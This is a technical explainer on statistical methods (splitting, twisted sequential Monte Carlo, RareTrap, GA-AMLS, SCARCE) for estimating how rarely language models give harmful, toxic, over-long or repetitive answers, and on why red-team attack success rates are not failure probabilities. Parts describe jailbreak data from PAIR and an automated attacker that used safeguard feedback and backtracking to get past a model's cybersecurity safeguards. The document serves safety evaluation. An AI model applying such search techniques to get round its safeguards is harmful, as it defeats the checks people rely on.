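After a run, an evaluator can estimate $\psi$ for any partial answer by adding the final weights of its harmful descendants and dividing the sum by the partial answer's weight at the time. These estimates show which checkpoints contribute most to the variance, but they can also mislead. In a plot by Liu and colleagues, random bins appear to contribute no variance, presumably because most of the runs with random bins produced no failures.

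### Toxic children's stories

The first experiment used TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. The prompt began a story about a girl who finds a huge cabinet in her living room, and the judge was a toxicity classifier. Direct sampling with 1,048,576 draws gave a reference probability of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$. Each Weighted Ensemble run used 14,336 particles.

Liu and colleagues compared three ways to form bins. The first was random, and the second used the judge's score for the unfinished story. The third used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group partial stories with similar hidden representations, which are lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each token. From the eighth checkpoint on, when there was more text to judge, the third method switched to the judge's score.

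In the table, relative error is the standard deviation between runs divided by the reference probability. The direct sampling row uses the formulas for independent draws. The last two rows show methods that learn a proposal, with gains calculated by applying the same gain formula to their reported spread.

| Method | Average estimate | Relative error of one run | Runs that returned zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
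| Direct sampling, 14,336 draws | | 237% | 84% | 1 |
| Representations averaged over all tokens, then score | $1.29 \times 10^{-5}$ | 161% | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Last token's representations from two layers, then score | $1.25 \times 10^{-5}$ | 167% | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Last token's representation from one layer, then score | $1.19 \times 10^{-5}$ | 236% | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Score only | $1.86 \times 10^{-5}$ | 386% | 5.9% | 0.38 |
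| Random bins | $2.14 \times 10^{-5}$ | 565% | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo (explained below) | $1.37 \times 10^{-5}$ | 348% | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| Importance sampling by Angell and colleagues | $1.67 \times 10^{-5}$ | 300% | 10.9% | 0.63 |

With the best bins, Weighted Ensemble would need about 3.7 million stories to reach a relative error of 10%, compared with about 8.1 million for direct sampling. This modest reduction may be optimistic because the table shows settings selected from many combinations of layers and switching points. A few dozen very uneven runs also give only a rough measure of spread.

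A run can find many failures and still give an inaccurate estimate. With score-only bins, 97% of the final stories were toxic and few runs gave an estimate of zero, yet the method did worse than direct sampling. The failures it found most easily had tiny weights, and much of the variance probably came from occasional stories that turned toxic while their weights were still large.

Liu and colleagues report a different "relative error", the distance between the average of all runs and the reference. It is 4.2% for the bins with the highest gain, 1.0% for the next best, 49.7% for score-only bins and 72.8% for random ones. These figures can't rank the methods, because all the averages are consistent with the same true value. Averaging 40 runs with a relative error of 161% still leaves an error of about 25%, and for random bins it leaves about 89%. The reference is based on only 13 failures,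 so its relative error is about 28%.

The Weighted Ensemble rates of zeros also don't fit the 40 seeds the paper reports. With 40 runs, every rate would be a multiple of 2.5%, but these rates match 1, 2, 3 and 31 runs out of 34.

### Harmful requests to larger models

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on StrongREJECT, the benchmark of harmful requests that Angell and colleagues used. Each run had 1,024 samples, there were only five runs per method, and the reference came from 10,000 direct samples. For Llama, three of the six categories of request gave these results, in percent:

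| Category | Reference | Hybrid bins | Score-only bins | Angell and colleagues | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Expected spread of direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59 | 2.23 ± 0.52 | 1.77 ± 0.41 | 1.79 ± 0.63 | 1.18 ± 0.54 | ± 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79 | 3.19 ± 0.76 | 2.06 ± 1.18 | 2.13 ± 0.72 | 0.79 ± 0.42 | ± 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.07 | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 0 | ± 0.16 |

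The hybrid bins, which again used representations first and the score later, came closest to the reference in all three categories. But these failures aren't very rare. On average, 1,024 direct samples would contain about 27 failures for disinformation, 39 for hate and harassment, and 2.6 for illegal goods. If the ± values are standard deviations between runs, as in the first experiment, the hybrid method was about as accurate as direct sampling for disinformation, somewhat less accurate for hate, and more accurate for illegal goods, the rarest of the three. Five runs are too few to tell how much more accurate it was for illegal goods.

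Hybrid bins also did little to raise the share of generated answers that were failures. That share was 2.9% for disinformation, hardly more than direct sampling would produce, and 2.3% for hate, which is less than direct sampling would produce. In the TinyStories experiment, the best bins had raised it from about one in 80,000 to 77%. The Llama experiment therefore shows that the method runs on a larger model and gives plausible answers, but not yet that splitting helps to find failures in that model. A better test would use requests with failure probabilities around $10^{-5}$, where direct sampling works poorly.

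The score-only estimates for disinformation also look suspiciously low, averaging more than three standard errors below the reference even after allowing for the reference's own error. Skew could explain this, since unbiased estimates of rare events usually come out too low and there were only a few runs to average. A mistake in the code could also explain it, and only more runs would show which is the cause.

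Hybrid bins require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. These evaluators could instead bin partial answers by the judge's score alone, or cluster them with a separate text-embedding model. Either choice could raise the estimate's variance but would not bias it.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

An algorithm can give each partial answer a number that predicts how it will end, instead of sorting partial answers into bins. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) trained functions called twists to do this in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Let $g_t$ be the twist for answers of $t$ tokens, with $g_0 = 1$. At the last token, the judge's verdict replaces the twist, so $g_T$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

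After each token, every particle gets the weight

$$w_t = \frac{p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})}{q(x_t \mid c, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})} \times \frac{g_t(x_1, \ldots, x_t)}{g_{t-1}(x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})},$$

where $q$ is the distribution from which the software drew the token. The algorithm then draws $N$ particles with probabilities proportional to these weights and moves on to the next token. The estimate is the average weight at the first token, times the average weight at the second, and so on to the end.

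If $q$ is the model itself, the first fraction is 1 and only the twists matter. A partial answer whose twist rises from 0.001 to 0.01 gets ten times as many copies, on average, as one whose twist stays where it was. Each of those copies represents a tenth as much probability, because the higher twist will appear in the denominator at the next token. Along any complete answer, the ratios cancel:

$$\frac{g_1}{1} \times \frac{g_2}{g_1} \times \cdots \times \frac{g_T}{g_{T-1}} = g_T.$$

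Only the judge's verdict remains. A poor twist copies the wrong partial answers, which raises the variance, but the average estimate is still $p$.

The cancellation works only if each twist has the same value both times it appears. Suppose training continues during the run, and an update doubles a particle's twist from 2 to 4 after the algorithm has used the 2. The next step then divides by 4, and the particle ends up with half the weight it should have. Freezing the twists before the run that produces the estimate prevents this. The twists are then fixed functions, however well or badly they were trained, just as levels from a pilot run are fixed numbers. *Foresight* (2026) also learns its twists before the estimate begins, but for rare events outside language models.

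A twist must also be positive wherever failure is still possible. If it is zero there, the algorithm permanently discards the partial answer, and the estimate is too low on average. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) therefore allows a zero only if no completion could count towards the result.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the best twist is proportional to the expected final value, which here is $\psi$, also the ideal score for splitting. If we had this twist and drew each token with probability proportional to the model's probability times the twist, the average weight would be $p$ at the first token and 1 at every later one, so every run would return exactly $p$. In practice $\psi$ can't be computed, so developers design twists by hand or train them.

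The paper also shows how to get upper bounds. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average, but with one exact sample from the distribution of failures, an evaluator can build a second estimate whose logarithm is too high on average. Direct sampling can supply that sample, though at a failure probability of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$ it takes about 80,000 answers on average.

### Learning twists when failures are very rare

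A twist has to learn from examples of failure, which may be very rare. In the cabinet story, 14,336 ordinary answers contain 0.18 failures on average. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) calls this a problem of sparse and uninformative rewards, and addresses it by repeatedly retraining the base model to make the desired outputs more likely.

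Levels offer another way to get training examples, because training can start with a milder event. On a second TinyStories prompt, about a rhinoceros, the probability of a toxicity score of 5 or more was $4.39 \times 10^{-5}$, while that of a score of 3 or more was $2.89 \times 10^{-4}$. A twist for the lower threshold would therefore have about 6.6 times as many training examples. It could then steer sampling towards higher scores and so supply examples for the next twist.

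*Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (August 2026), by four of the five people who wrote the Weighted Ensemble paper, combines twists with levels. In their later paper, Liu and colleagues group it with methods that learn a proposal, a step that Weighted Ensemble avoids. They report that Weighted Ensemble took less time than both twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the method of Angell and colleagues, with similar hardware use.

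The cancellation argument holds for any twists and levels if the evaluator fixes them before the final run, starts that run with new particles and uses the judge's real threshold at the end. It doesn't hold for an estimate built from the training stages, where the same particles may set a level and then count towards the fraction that passes it. This reuse can bring back the biases of adaptive levels.

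### Redefining failure after the run

A developer may lower the threshold for a harmful answer, or add a new category of harm, after a run has finished. With Weighted Ensemble, the evaluator can apply the new definition to the stored answers and add up the weights again, without repeating the run. This requires keeping every final answer and its weight, including the harmless ones. Liu and colleagues prove that the new estimate is also unbiased. The proof holds for any bins, so those designed for the old definition remain valid.

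They tested this with the rhinoceros story, aiming every method at a toxicity score of 5 or more and then reusing the samples for lower thresholds. At a threshold of 3, the reference was $2.89 \times 10^{-4}$ and Weighted Ensemble with averaged representations gave $2.85 \times 10^{-4}$. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave $1.13 \times 10^{-4}$ and the method of Angell and colleagues gave $1.21 \times 10^{-4}$, both less than half the reference. A perfect proposal for the original threshold never produces answers that count as failures only at the lower one, and a realistic proposal may produce them so rarely, and with such large weights, that most runs miss them.

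Weighted Ensemble is well suited to a lowered threshold because the new failures resemble the old ones. If the new failure category is unrelated to toxicity, the bins may have left few particles in it, in which case the estimate will be noisy, though still unbiased.

The result holds for "any fixed finite collection" of events, so it does not cover a new definition of failure chosen by looking at the samples. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of borderline answer, each with probability $10^{-6}$, and a run contains ten of them, each with weight $10^{-4}$. Their total weight of $10^{-3}$ is a good estimate of the probability of all 1,000 kinds together. But if reviewers read the run and add just those ten kinds to the definition of failure, the estimate of their probability from the same run is $10^{-3}$, when the true value is $10^{-5}$.

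Choosing from a list drawn up beforehand doesn't solve the problem if the choice depends on the results. Each of five thresholds may have an unbiased estimate, but the estimate that is lowest relative to its true value will tend to be one that came out low by chance. Reporting all five avoids this. An evaluator who wants to learn from the samples can read the answers from one set of runs to settle the new definition, then estimate its probability from runs nobody has looked at yet.

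## How is splitting applied to a distribution of prompts?

To refresh a copy of a prompt, a splitting algorithm edits the complete text, because the model receives the prompt whole and the score depends on all of it. When splitting answers, the algorithm instead keeps the opening of the copy and has the model write a new ending.

Text is hard to change gradually because tokens are discrete. Replacing one word can make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, or the reverse. A small edit to a high-scoring prompt may therefore score far below the current level, and the algorithm then has to reject it. Angell and colleagues likewise found that their harm estimates can show how sensitive a model is to changes in its input.

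The edits also have to respect the reference distribution $D$. The standard recipe, Metropolis–Hastings, proposes a change from prompt $c$ to prompt $c'$ with probability $q(c, c')$. If $c'$ still reaches the level, the algorithm accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{D(c')\,q(c', c)}{D(c)\,q(c, c')}\right).$$

This requires knowing how probable the two prompts are relative to each other. That is easy for Wu and Hilton's artificial distributions, which draw every token independently, but infeasible for a log of real messages. An edited message may be plausible, but nobody knows its probability, and under a uniform draw from the log that probability is zero unless the message matches another entry.

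If a language model writes the prompts, the algorithm can modify them without computing their probabilities. It can cut a prompt at a random position and have the same model write a new ending. Given the part that stays, the old and new endings are independent draws from the same distribution, so the move satisfies detailed balance with respect to $D$. Earlier cuts make larger changes to the prompt.

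### Images came first

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used adaptive splitting to estimate how often a random change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it. Their reference distribution is uniform over all images within a set distance of the original. If $z_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$, and $c$ is the original label, the score function is

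$$s = \max_{i \ne c} z_i - z_c,$$

and failure begins at $s = 0$. Pixels vary continuously, so a small step usually changes $s$ only a little. Every allowed image is also equally likely, so with symmetric proposals the ratio in the acceptance formula is always 1. Neither difficulty with prompts arises.

The first test of the method used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, which proves whether any failing input exists, had already shown that 172 of 500 specified properties could fail. Splitting with 10,000 particles found failures for all 172 and none for the rest. Direct sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight of the rarest failures and took about three minutes per run, compared with three seconds for splitting. On larger image classifiers, splitting agreed with direct sampling wherever direct sampling was feasible. Splitting needed more moves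 per level when the inputs had more dimensions.

Webb and colleagues warn that the method may not suit situations with a deliberate adversary. The failing inputs may have so little probability that splitting never finds them, and an adversary doesn't care how improbable they are.

### RareTrap: moving a vector instead of a prompt

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply the same idea to text with a method called RareTrap. It never edits a prompt directly. Instead, it moves a list of 200 numbers and converts the list into a prompt each time. The conversion uses a surrogate, usually a small language model, for its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. Each particle goes through these steps:

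1. Draw a vector $z$ of 200 independent numbers from the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution.
2. For each of the prompt's 40 positions, turn $z$ into a point in the surrogate's embedding space.
3. Replace each point with the nearest token, and join the 40 tokens into a text.
4. Send the text to the model under test, called the target, and collect its answer.
5. Give the answer a severity score, such as its length.

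The point for position $\ell$ is

$$e_\ell = \mu + C^{1/2}\, Q\, R_\ell\, z,$$

where $\mu$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token embeddings. The matrix $Q$ places the 200 numbers in the larger embedding space, and $R_\ell$ rotates them differently for each position. RareTrap draws $Q$ and the rotations at random once and then keeps them fixed, so the same $z$ always gives the same prompt.

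Splitting then works on $z$. RareTrap starts with 1,000 vectors, keeps the 100 with the most severe answers, and makes nine successive moves from each. A move shifts every coordinate by a small random amount and accepts each shift, from $z_d$ to $z'_d$, with probability $\min(1, e^{(z_d^2 - z_d'^2)/2})$, which is the Metropolis–Hastings rule for a normal distribution. The new vector replaces the old one only if its answer reaches the current level. Each level after the first takes 900 calls to the target.

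The probability of a prompt is the total probability, under the normal distribution, of all the vectors that map to it. RareTrap doesn't have to calculate this probability, because the moves only compare vectors. It needs only the target model's answers, so the target can be a commercial model accessed through an interface.

RareTrap makes prompt probabilities tractable by defining its own reference distribution, but the prompts in it are short strings of characters from mixed scripts, with no clear request. RareTrap doesn't help with a distribution of real requests.

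### Over-long and repetitive answers

Eshra and colleagues study two kinds of failure. An over-long answer has at least 20,000 tokens. A repetitive one scores at least 0.99 on

$$1 - D_2 D_3 D_4,$$

where $D_n$ is the number of distinct runs of $n$ consecutive tokens divided by the number of all such runs. Both failures waste computing power. Neither involves harmful content, and the paper doesn't test whether RareTrap can estimate how often a model gives dangerous advice.

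The table shows the estimates for ten open models, each tested with two surrogates. The first surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B for every model. The second was the target model itself for the first eight models and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for the last two.

| Target | Over-long, Qwen3-0.6B | Over-long, second surrogate | Repetitive, Qwen3-0.6B | Repetitive, second surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
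| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.385 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.990 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.160 | 0.350 | 0.225 | 0.455 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.074 | 0.027 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.018 | 0.305 | 0.064 | 0.485 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.016 | 0.0039 | 0.023 | 0.0073 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.0093 | 0.545 | 0.018 | 0.575 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0039 | 0.0033 | 0.0061 | 0.00041 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.072 | 0.086 | 0.050 | 0.00088 |
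| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.0013 | 0.0067 | 0.057 | 0.0061 |

Many of these failures aren't rare. RareTrap first tries 200 prompts and simply reports the failure rate if at least 20 fail, which happened in 16 of the 40 cases, so those figures come from direct sampling. (Letting the results decide when to stop also makes estimates near the boundary slightly too high. At a true probability of 0.1, they would average about 0.107.)

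The answers often contain a reason to stop. One from the DeepSeek model includes the sentence "I'm confused" and then continues for about 18,000 more tokens. An answer that fails to end tends to run to whatever limit applies. Raising this model's limit from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens only lowered the estimate from 0.160 to 0.115.

The researchers also tested two commercial models for over-long answers, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. For GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, the estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 0.013. In nearly all of those answers, hidden reasoning used all the available tokens, so the user would have seen nothing. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimate was $3.35 \times 10^{-4}$ at 20,000 tokens with high reasoning effort, and $2.33 \times 10^{-4}$ at 6,000 tokens with medium effort. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts for Sonnet,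 so its estimates apply to the model and filter combined.

Splitting is most useful for probabilities as small as these last ones. The run that gave $3.35 \times 10^{-4}$ took 3,700 calls. With the same number of calls, direct sampling would produce 1.2 failures on average and have a relative error of about 90%. Splitting would have a relative error of about 17% if its particles were independent, but the real error is larger because most particles come from chains that started at 100 survivors.

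Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against direct sampling in four settings, running it five times in each. The average of the five runs was inside direct sampling's 95% interval in all four settings. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons covered.

### What the surrogate changes

Changing the surrogate changes the prompts, and therefore the failure probability. The paper reports shifts of up to two orders of magnitude, though the largest in its table is a factor of about 59, for over-long answers from Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. Other settings, such as prompt length, also affect the probability. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, lengthening the prompts from 20 to 80 tokens cut Qwen3-14B's estimated probability of an over-long answer from 0.010 to 0.00086.

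The authors therefore warn against reading the figures as rates users would see in deployment. They recommend keeping the surrogate and other settings fixed when comparing models. That makes a comparison fair for one distribution of meaningless strings, but the models could rank differently under another distribution.

The paper also warns that ties can bias the estimates and that RareTrap doesn't correct for them. Ties occur when two vectors give the same prompt or two prompts give answers of the same length. In one test of Qwen3-14B, with 100 numbers per vector instead of 200, the first and second levels were both 275 tokens, which means that at least nine tenths of the particles had stopped at exactly 275. Multiplying by 0.1 when the level hasn't changed would make the estimate ten times too low. The paper gives no estimate for that setting.

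An evaluator could replace answer length with a harmfulness score, but prompts that contain no request seldom give a model anything harmful to comply with. The result would therefore be weak evidence of how the model handles dangerous requests.

### Splitting inside the model

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* uses Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), a method that works on a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) rather than on text. The paper uses Wu and Hilton's benchmark, where a failure means that a particular target token gets the highest score. In the small models tested, which have one, two or four layers, which token scores highest depends on 512 activations just before the final step.

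GA-AMLS runs the model on 65,536 random prompts and records these activations. It then whitens them by shifting, rotating and rescaling them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Next it models the whitened activations with a distribution $\pi$, in which each coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. This resembles a normal distribution but makes extreme values much more common.

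The score of an activation vector $u$ is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so failure begins at 0. The algorithm carries 2,000 particles, keeps about 40% at each level and refreshes the copies with 900 moves each. A move proposes

$$u' = u + h\,\nabla \log \pi(u) + \sqrt{2h}\;\xi,$$

where $h$ sets the step size and $\xi$ is normal random noise. The gradient term pulls particles back towards typical activations. For one coordinate with value $x$, it equals $-6x/(5 + x^2)$, which is $-1$ at $x = 1$ and only about $-0.57$ at $x = 10$. A normal distribution would give $-10$ there, so the Student-t distribution lets particles stray much further. The algorithm rejects any proposal below the current level and applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule to the rest. The levels, not the gradient, lead the particles towards failure.

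The main alternative is quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), from Wu and Hilton. It divides each recorded activation vector into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then combines the first part of every vector with every remainder, so $n$ vectors give $n^2$ combinations, and estimates how often a combination produces the target. QLD assumes the two parts are independent, but whitening the vectors only makes them uncorrelated. In the tests, QLD usually overestimated the probability, especially for the rarest tokens.

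### Which errors cost more

Comparing the methods requires a decision about how bad different errors are. The paper's loss function for a true probability $q$ and an estimate $p$ is

$$B(q \mid p) = \int_q^p (t - q)\,(t + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\, dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily overestimates are penalized relative to underestimates. Before averaging over tokens, the paper multiplies each loss by $q^{\alpha - 2}$, so that a tenfold error gives about the same loss whether the true probability is $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the loss is about 3.0 for an estimate ten times too high or ten times too low. At $\alpha = 2$, it is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low.

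For true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, the average losses were:

| Layers in the model | GA-AMLS, $\alpha = 1.5$ | QLD, $\alpha = 1.5$ | GA-AMLS, $\alpha = 2$ | QLD, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

GA-AMLS does better or about equally well when both kinds of error are penalized equally, and QLD does better when underestimates are penalized more. GA-AMLS is more accurate for most tokens, but a few of its estimates are thousands of times too low. Its advantage is mostly in the rarest events, where the reference values are least certain. It takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD. At $\alpha = 1.5$, both do better than two importance sampling methods that search for prompts directly, which often find no failures and return zero.

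### An unbiased estimate of the wrong probability

GA-AMLS draws its particles from $\pi$, a description of the activations, and not from the activations that real prompts produce. Let $p_\pi$ be the probability of failure under $\pi$, and $p_D$ the probability under the distribution of prompts. The error in the average estimate has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{p}] - p_D = \left(\mathbb{E}[\hat{p}] - p_\pi\right) + \left(p_\pi - p_D\right).$$

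More particles and better moves shrink the first part but not the second, so even a perfect splitting algorithm would be unbiased only for $p_\pi$.

The second part can be very large because the probability of a rare event depends on the tails of a distribution, where there is little data to fit. If failure meant a single coordinate above 5, its probability would be about 0.002 under the Student-t distribution and $3 \times 10^{-7}$ under a standard normal one, a factor of about 7,000. Real failures depend on many coordinates, so their probability also depends on how those coordinates' extremes coincide.

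A small test in the paper shows the effect for 12 target tokens, with prompts of random hexadecimal characters. With a normal distribution, about 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low, compared with 8% for a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and none for one with three. With five degrees of freedom, the share also fell to zero when the paper replaced the independent coordinates with a version of the Student-t distribution in which extreme values tend to occur together.

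Repeated runs don't reveal this kind of bias. In the paper's experiments, five runs of GA-AMLS per token gave similar estimates, and differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance of the error on a logarithmic scale. An interval computed from those runs would be narrow and could still be far from the true probability. The practical check is to compare estimates with direct sampling on milder events, though a good fit there doesn't guarantee a good fit on more extreme events.

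Even the claim about $p_\pi$ needs a qualification. The published algorithm takes its first particles from real activations, and only the later moves follow $\pi$. With a fixed first level $L_1$ and moves that mix perfectly, the average estimate would be

$$P_D(s \ge L_1) \times \frac{P_\pi(s \ge 0)}{P_\pi(s \ge L_1)},$$

which mixes the two distributions. This probably matters little, since reaching the first level is common under both. A further small bias comes from setting levels during the run.

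Another drawback of working with activations is that a failing particle may not correspond to any possible prompt. A run can therefore estimate how common failures are without producing an example to read or fix.

RareTrap doesn't have a fitted model in this sense, because its artificial distribution is the stated reference distribution. But an evaluator who used its estimates for real traffic would face the same problem, with $p_\pi - p_D$ as the difference between the probabilities for meaningless strings and for real messages.

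### Learning the score from known failures

All these methods need a score that rises as a prompt gets closer to failure. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns this score from examples. It uses the hidden representations of known failures and normal cases to build "rulers" that measure how close a new case is to the failures, and splitting uses the ruler as its score.

For language models, they took representations from Llama Guard, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. The test data were 40,320 records of attacks by PAIR, a program in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get past another's safety training. A ruler score isn't the same as a jailbreak, so they correct for the difference. If $T$ is a real jailbreak and $A$ means that the ruler's score passes a threshold, then

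$$P(T) = P(A) \times \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(A \mid T)}.$$

With the best ruler, the corrected estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correction needs labelled jailbreaks from the same distribution, and $P(T)$ can already be estimated directly from those labels. Suppose 10,000 labelled conversations include 1,000 jailbreaks, and the ruler flags 1,500 conversations, of which 750 are jailbreaks. The formula gives $0.15 \times 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.1$, which is the fraction of the labelled conversations that are jailbreaks. Any ruler would give the same answer as long as splitting estimated $P(A)$ correctly. When Wang and colleagues applied the ruler to a different style of attack, the error was about 42% with the old correction and 2.93% after they refitted it.

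The jailbreaks weren't rare among the attacks either, since PAIR succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases at each turn. The paper gets small probabilities by multiplying the success rate by $\eta$, the assumed fraction of users who are attackers. At $\eta = 0.001$, a success rate of 10% becomes $10^{-4}$. With a thousand ordinary attacks, we could estimate that 10% with a relative error of about 9%, and multiplying by a known constant leaves the relative error unchanged. The calculation also assumes that other users contribute almost nothing. If one in 10,000 of their requests caused a violation, the total would double.

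SCARCE claims an "upper envelope" instead of unbiasedness. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the running estimate never exceeds $1/\delta$ times the true probability of the levels reached so far. Like the lower bound from Markov's inequality, this limits only overestimates. The proof assumes that, given the history, each level's estimated fraction is on average no higher than the true fraction. At intermediate levels, the estimated fraction is a fixed number, such as 0.1, and the history already determines the level. The assumption therefore holds only if every level leaves at least a tenth of the remaining probability above it, but a level set from a finite sample leaves less than that about half the time. A similar bound may still hold, since the ratio of estimated to true fraction averages 1 in the ideal case of adaptive splitting, but it would need a different proof.

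### When the answer is random too

So far each prompt has had one score, which requires the target to answer it the same way every time, but most chatbots don't. RareTrap used greedy decoding for the open models, but ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their providers' usual random sampling.

The solution is to treat the prompt and its answer as one particle, $(c, x)$, with probability $D(c)\,p(x \mid c)$. The failure probability is then the overall $P$ from the first section, which averages over both prompts and answers. To refresh a particle, the algorithm proposes a new prompt $c'$, draws a new answer $x'$ from the model, and accepts the pair if it reaches the current level. If the prompt move is balanced under $D$, the combined move is balanced as well, because

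$$D(c)\,p(x \mid c) \times q(c, c')\,p(x' \mid c') = D(c')\,p(x' \mid c') \times q(c', c)\,p(x \mid c).$$

The algorithm must store each answer with its prompt. If it queried surviving prompts again, some would fall below levels they had already passed, and the factorisation would no longer apply. If RareTrap stored the original scores, its figures for the two commercial models are estimates of this combined probability.

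Such moves can be inefficient. A prompt that gives an over-long answer 1% of the time may survive because of one such answer. Nearly every proposed change to the prompt will then fail because the new answer is of ordinary length. Moves that keep the prompt and redraw only the end of the answer help, but they don't explore new prompts.

Another option is to draw the prompts once and split only the answers. Liu and colleagues tested Weighted Ensemble on selected prompts one at a time, but their proof also holds if each particle starts with its own random prompt. The theorem on adaptive levels for token-by-token generation holds too, because the prompt is the first state of the Markov chain. The estimate is exactly unbiased with either method. However, a run only tests the prompts in its initial draw. This works well if many prompts have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, but not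 if one prompt in a million always produces one. If a language model writes the prompts, the algorithm can also split them token by token, as long as some score distinguishes promising beginnings from others.

### Selecting prompts by their estimated failure rate

An evaluator may give each prompt a single score, $\hat{Q}(c)$, by sampling several answers and taking the fraction that fail. This score is an unbiased estimate of the prompt's failure probability $Q(c)$, so averaging it over prompts drawn from $D$ gives an unbiased estimate of $P$. But if splitting selects prompts whose $\hat{Q}(c)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, it estimates $P(\hat{Q}(c) \ge \tau)$, which differs from both $P$ and the share of prompts with $Q(c) \ge \tau$.

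Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 fails half the time and all the others fail 5% of the time. The evaluator samples ten answers per prompt and looks for prompts with at least three failures, an estimated rate of 30% or more. An ordinary prompt gets three or more failures with probability 0.0115, and a dangerous one with probability 0.945. The three quantities are then far apart:

| Quantity | Value |
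|---|---|
| Overall failure probability, $P$ | 0.050 |
| Share of prompts that really fail at least 30% of the time | 0.0001 |
| Share of prompts with at least three failures in ten answers | 0.0116 |

Splitting on the estimated rate would target the last number, and more than 99% of the prompts it selected would be ordinary ones that happened to produce unusually many harmful answers. Sampling more answers per prompt would help, though using more particles would not. The number of answers needed grows quickly as dangerous prompts become rarer relative to ordinary ones.

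The estimated failure rate can still guide the search. The evaluator can include the sampled answers in the particle, use the number that fail to score it at the intermediate levels, and sample one more answer that alone determines whether the particle counts as a failure. As before, every particle whose extra answer fails must get the top score, however many of its other answers failed. If the levels are fixed in advance, this gives an unbiased estimate of $P$. To estimate how often a selected prompt fails, the evaluator has to sample new answers to it, because the prompt was selected based on the old ones.

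## What goes wrong when a red team's success rate is read as a failure probability?

Splitting starts from a stated distribution of prompts and selects among them by a fixed rule, whereas red-teamers choose whatever prompts look promising, by hand or with a program. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a chatbot model, describes both kinds of red-teaming. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 74 hours testing the model's cybersecurity safeguards and sent over 6,500 requests. An automated attacker could call the model up to 400 times. It received feedback on which requests the safeguards blocked, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.

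The attack success rate is the share of attacks that make the model fail. Like a failure probability, it is failures divided by tries, but it can represent several different quantities.

### Five different rates

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one ordinary request in a million. A red team writes ten prompts, of which nine fail 1% of the time and one fails 20% of the time. The team never thinks of the worst possible prompt, which fails 90% of the time. All the rates in this table are true of the same model:

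| Quantity | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the reference distribution | $P = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}[Q(c)]$ | 0.000001 |
| One prompt's failure probability | $Q(c)$ | 0.01 for the first prompt |
| Average over the $n$ prompts tried | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i Q(c_i)$ | 0.029 |
| Success probability of a specified attack with a set budget | $P(\text{at least one failure within the budget})$ | 0.27 for sending each of the ten prompts once |
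| Worst prompt's rate | $\max_c Q(c)$ | 0.9 |

An operator who wants to predict the number of harmful answers per day needs the average over the reference distribution. Someone worried about a determined attacker cares more about the 27% or the 90%. A search can only give a lower bound on the worst prompt's rate, because an untried prompt may be worse.

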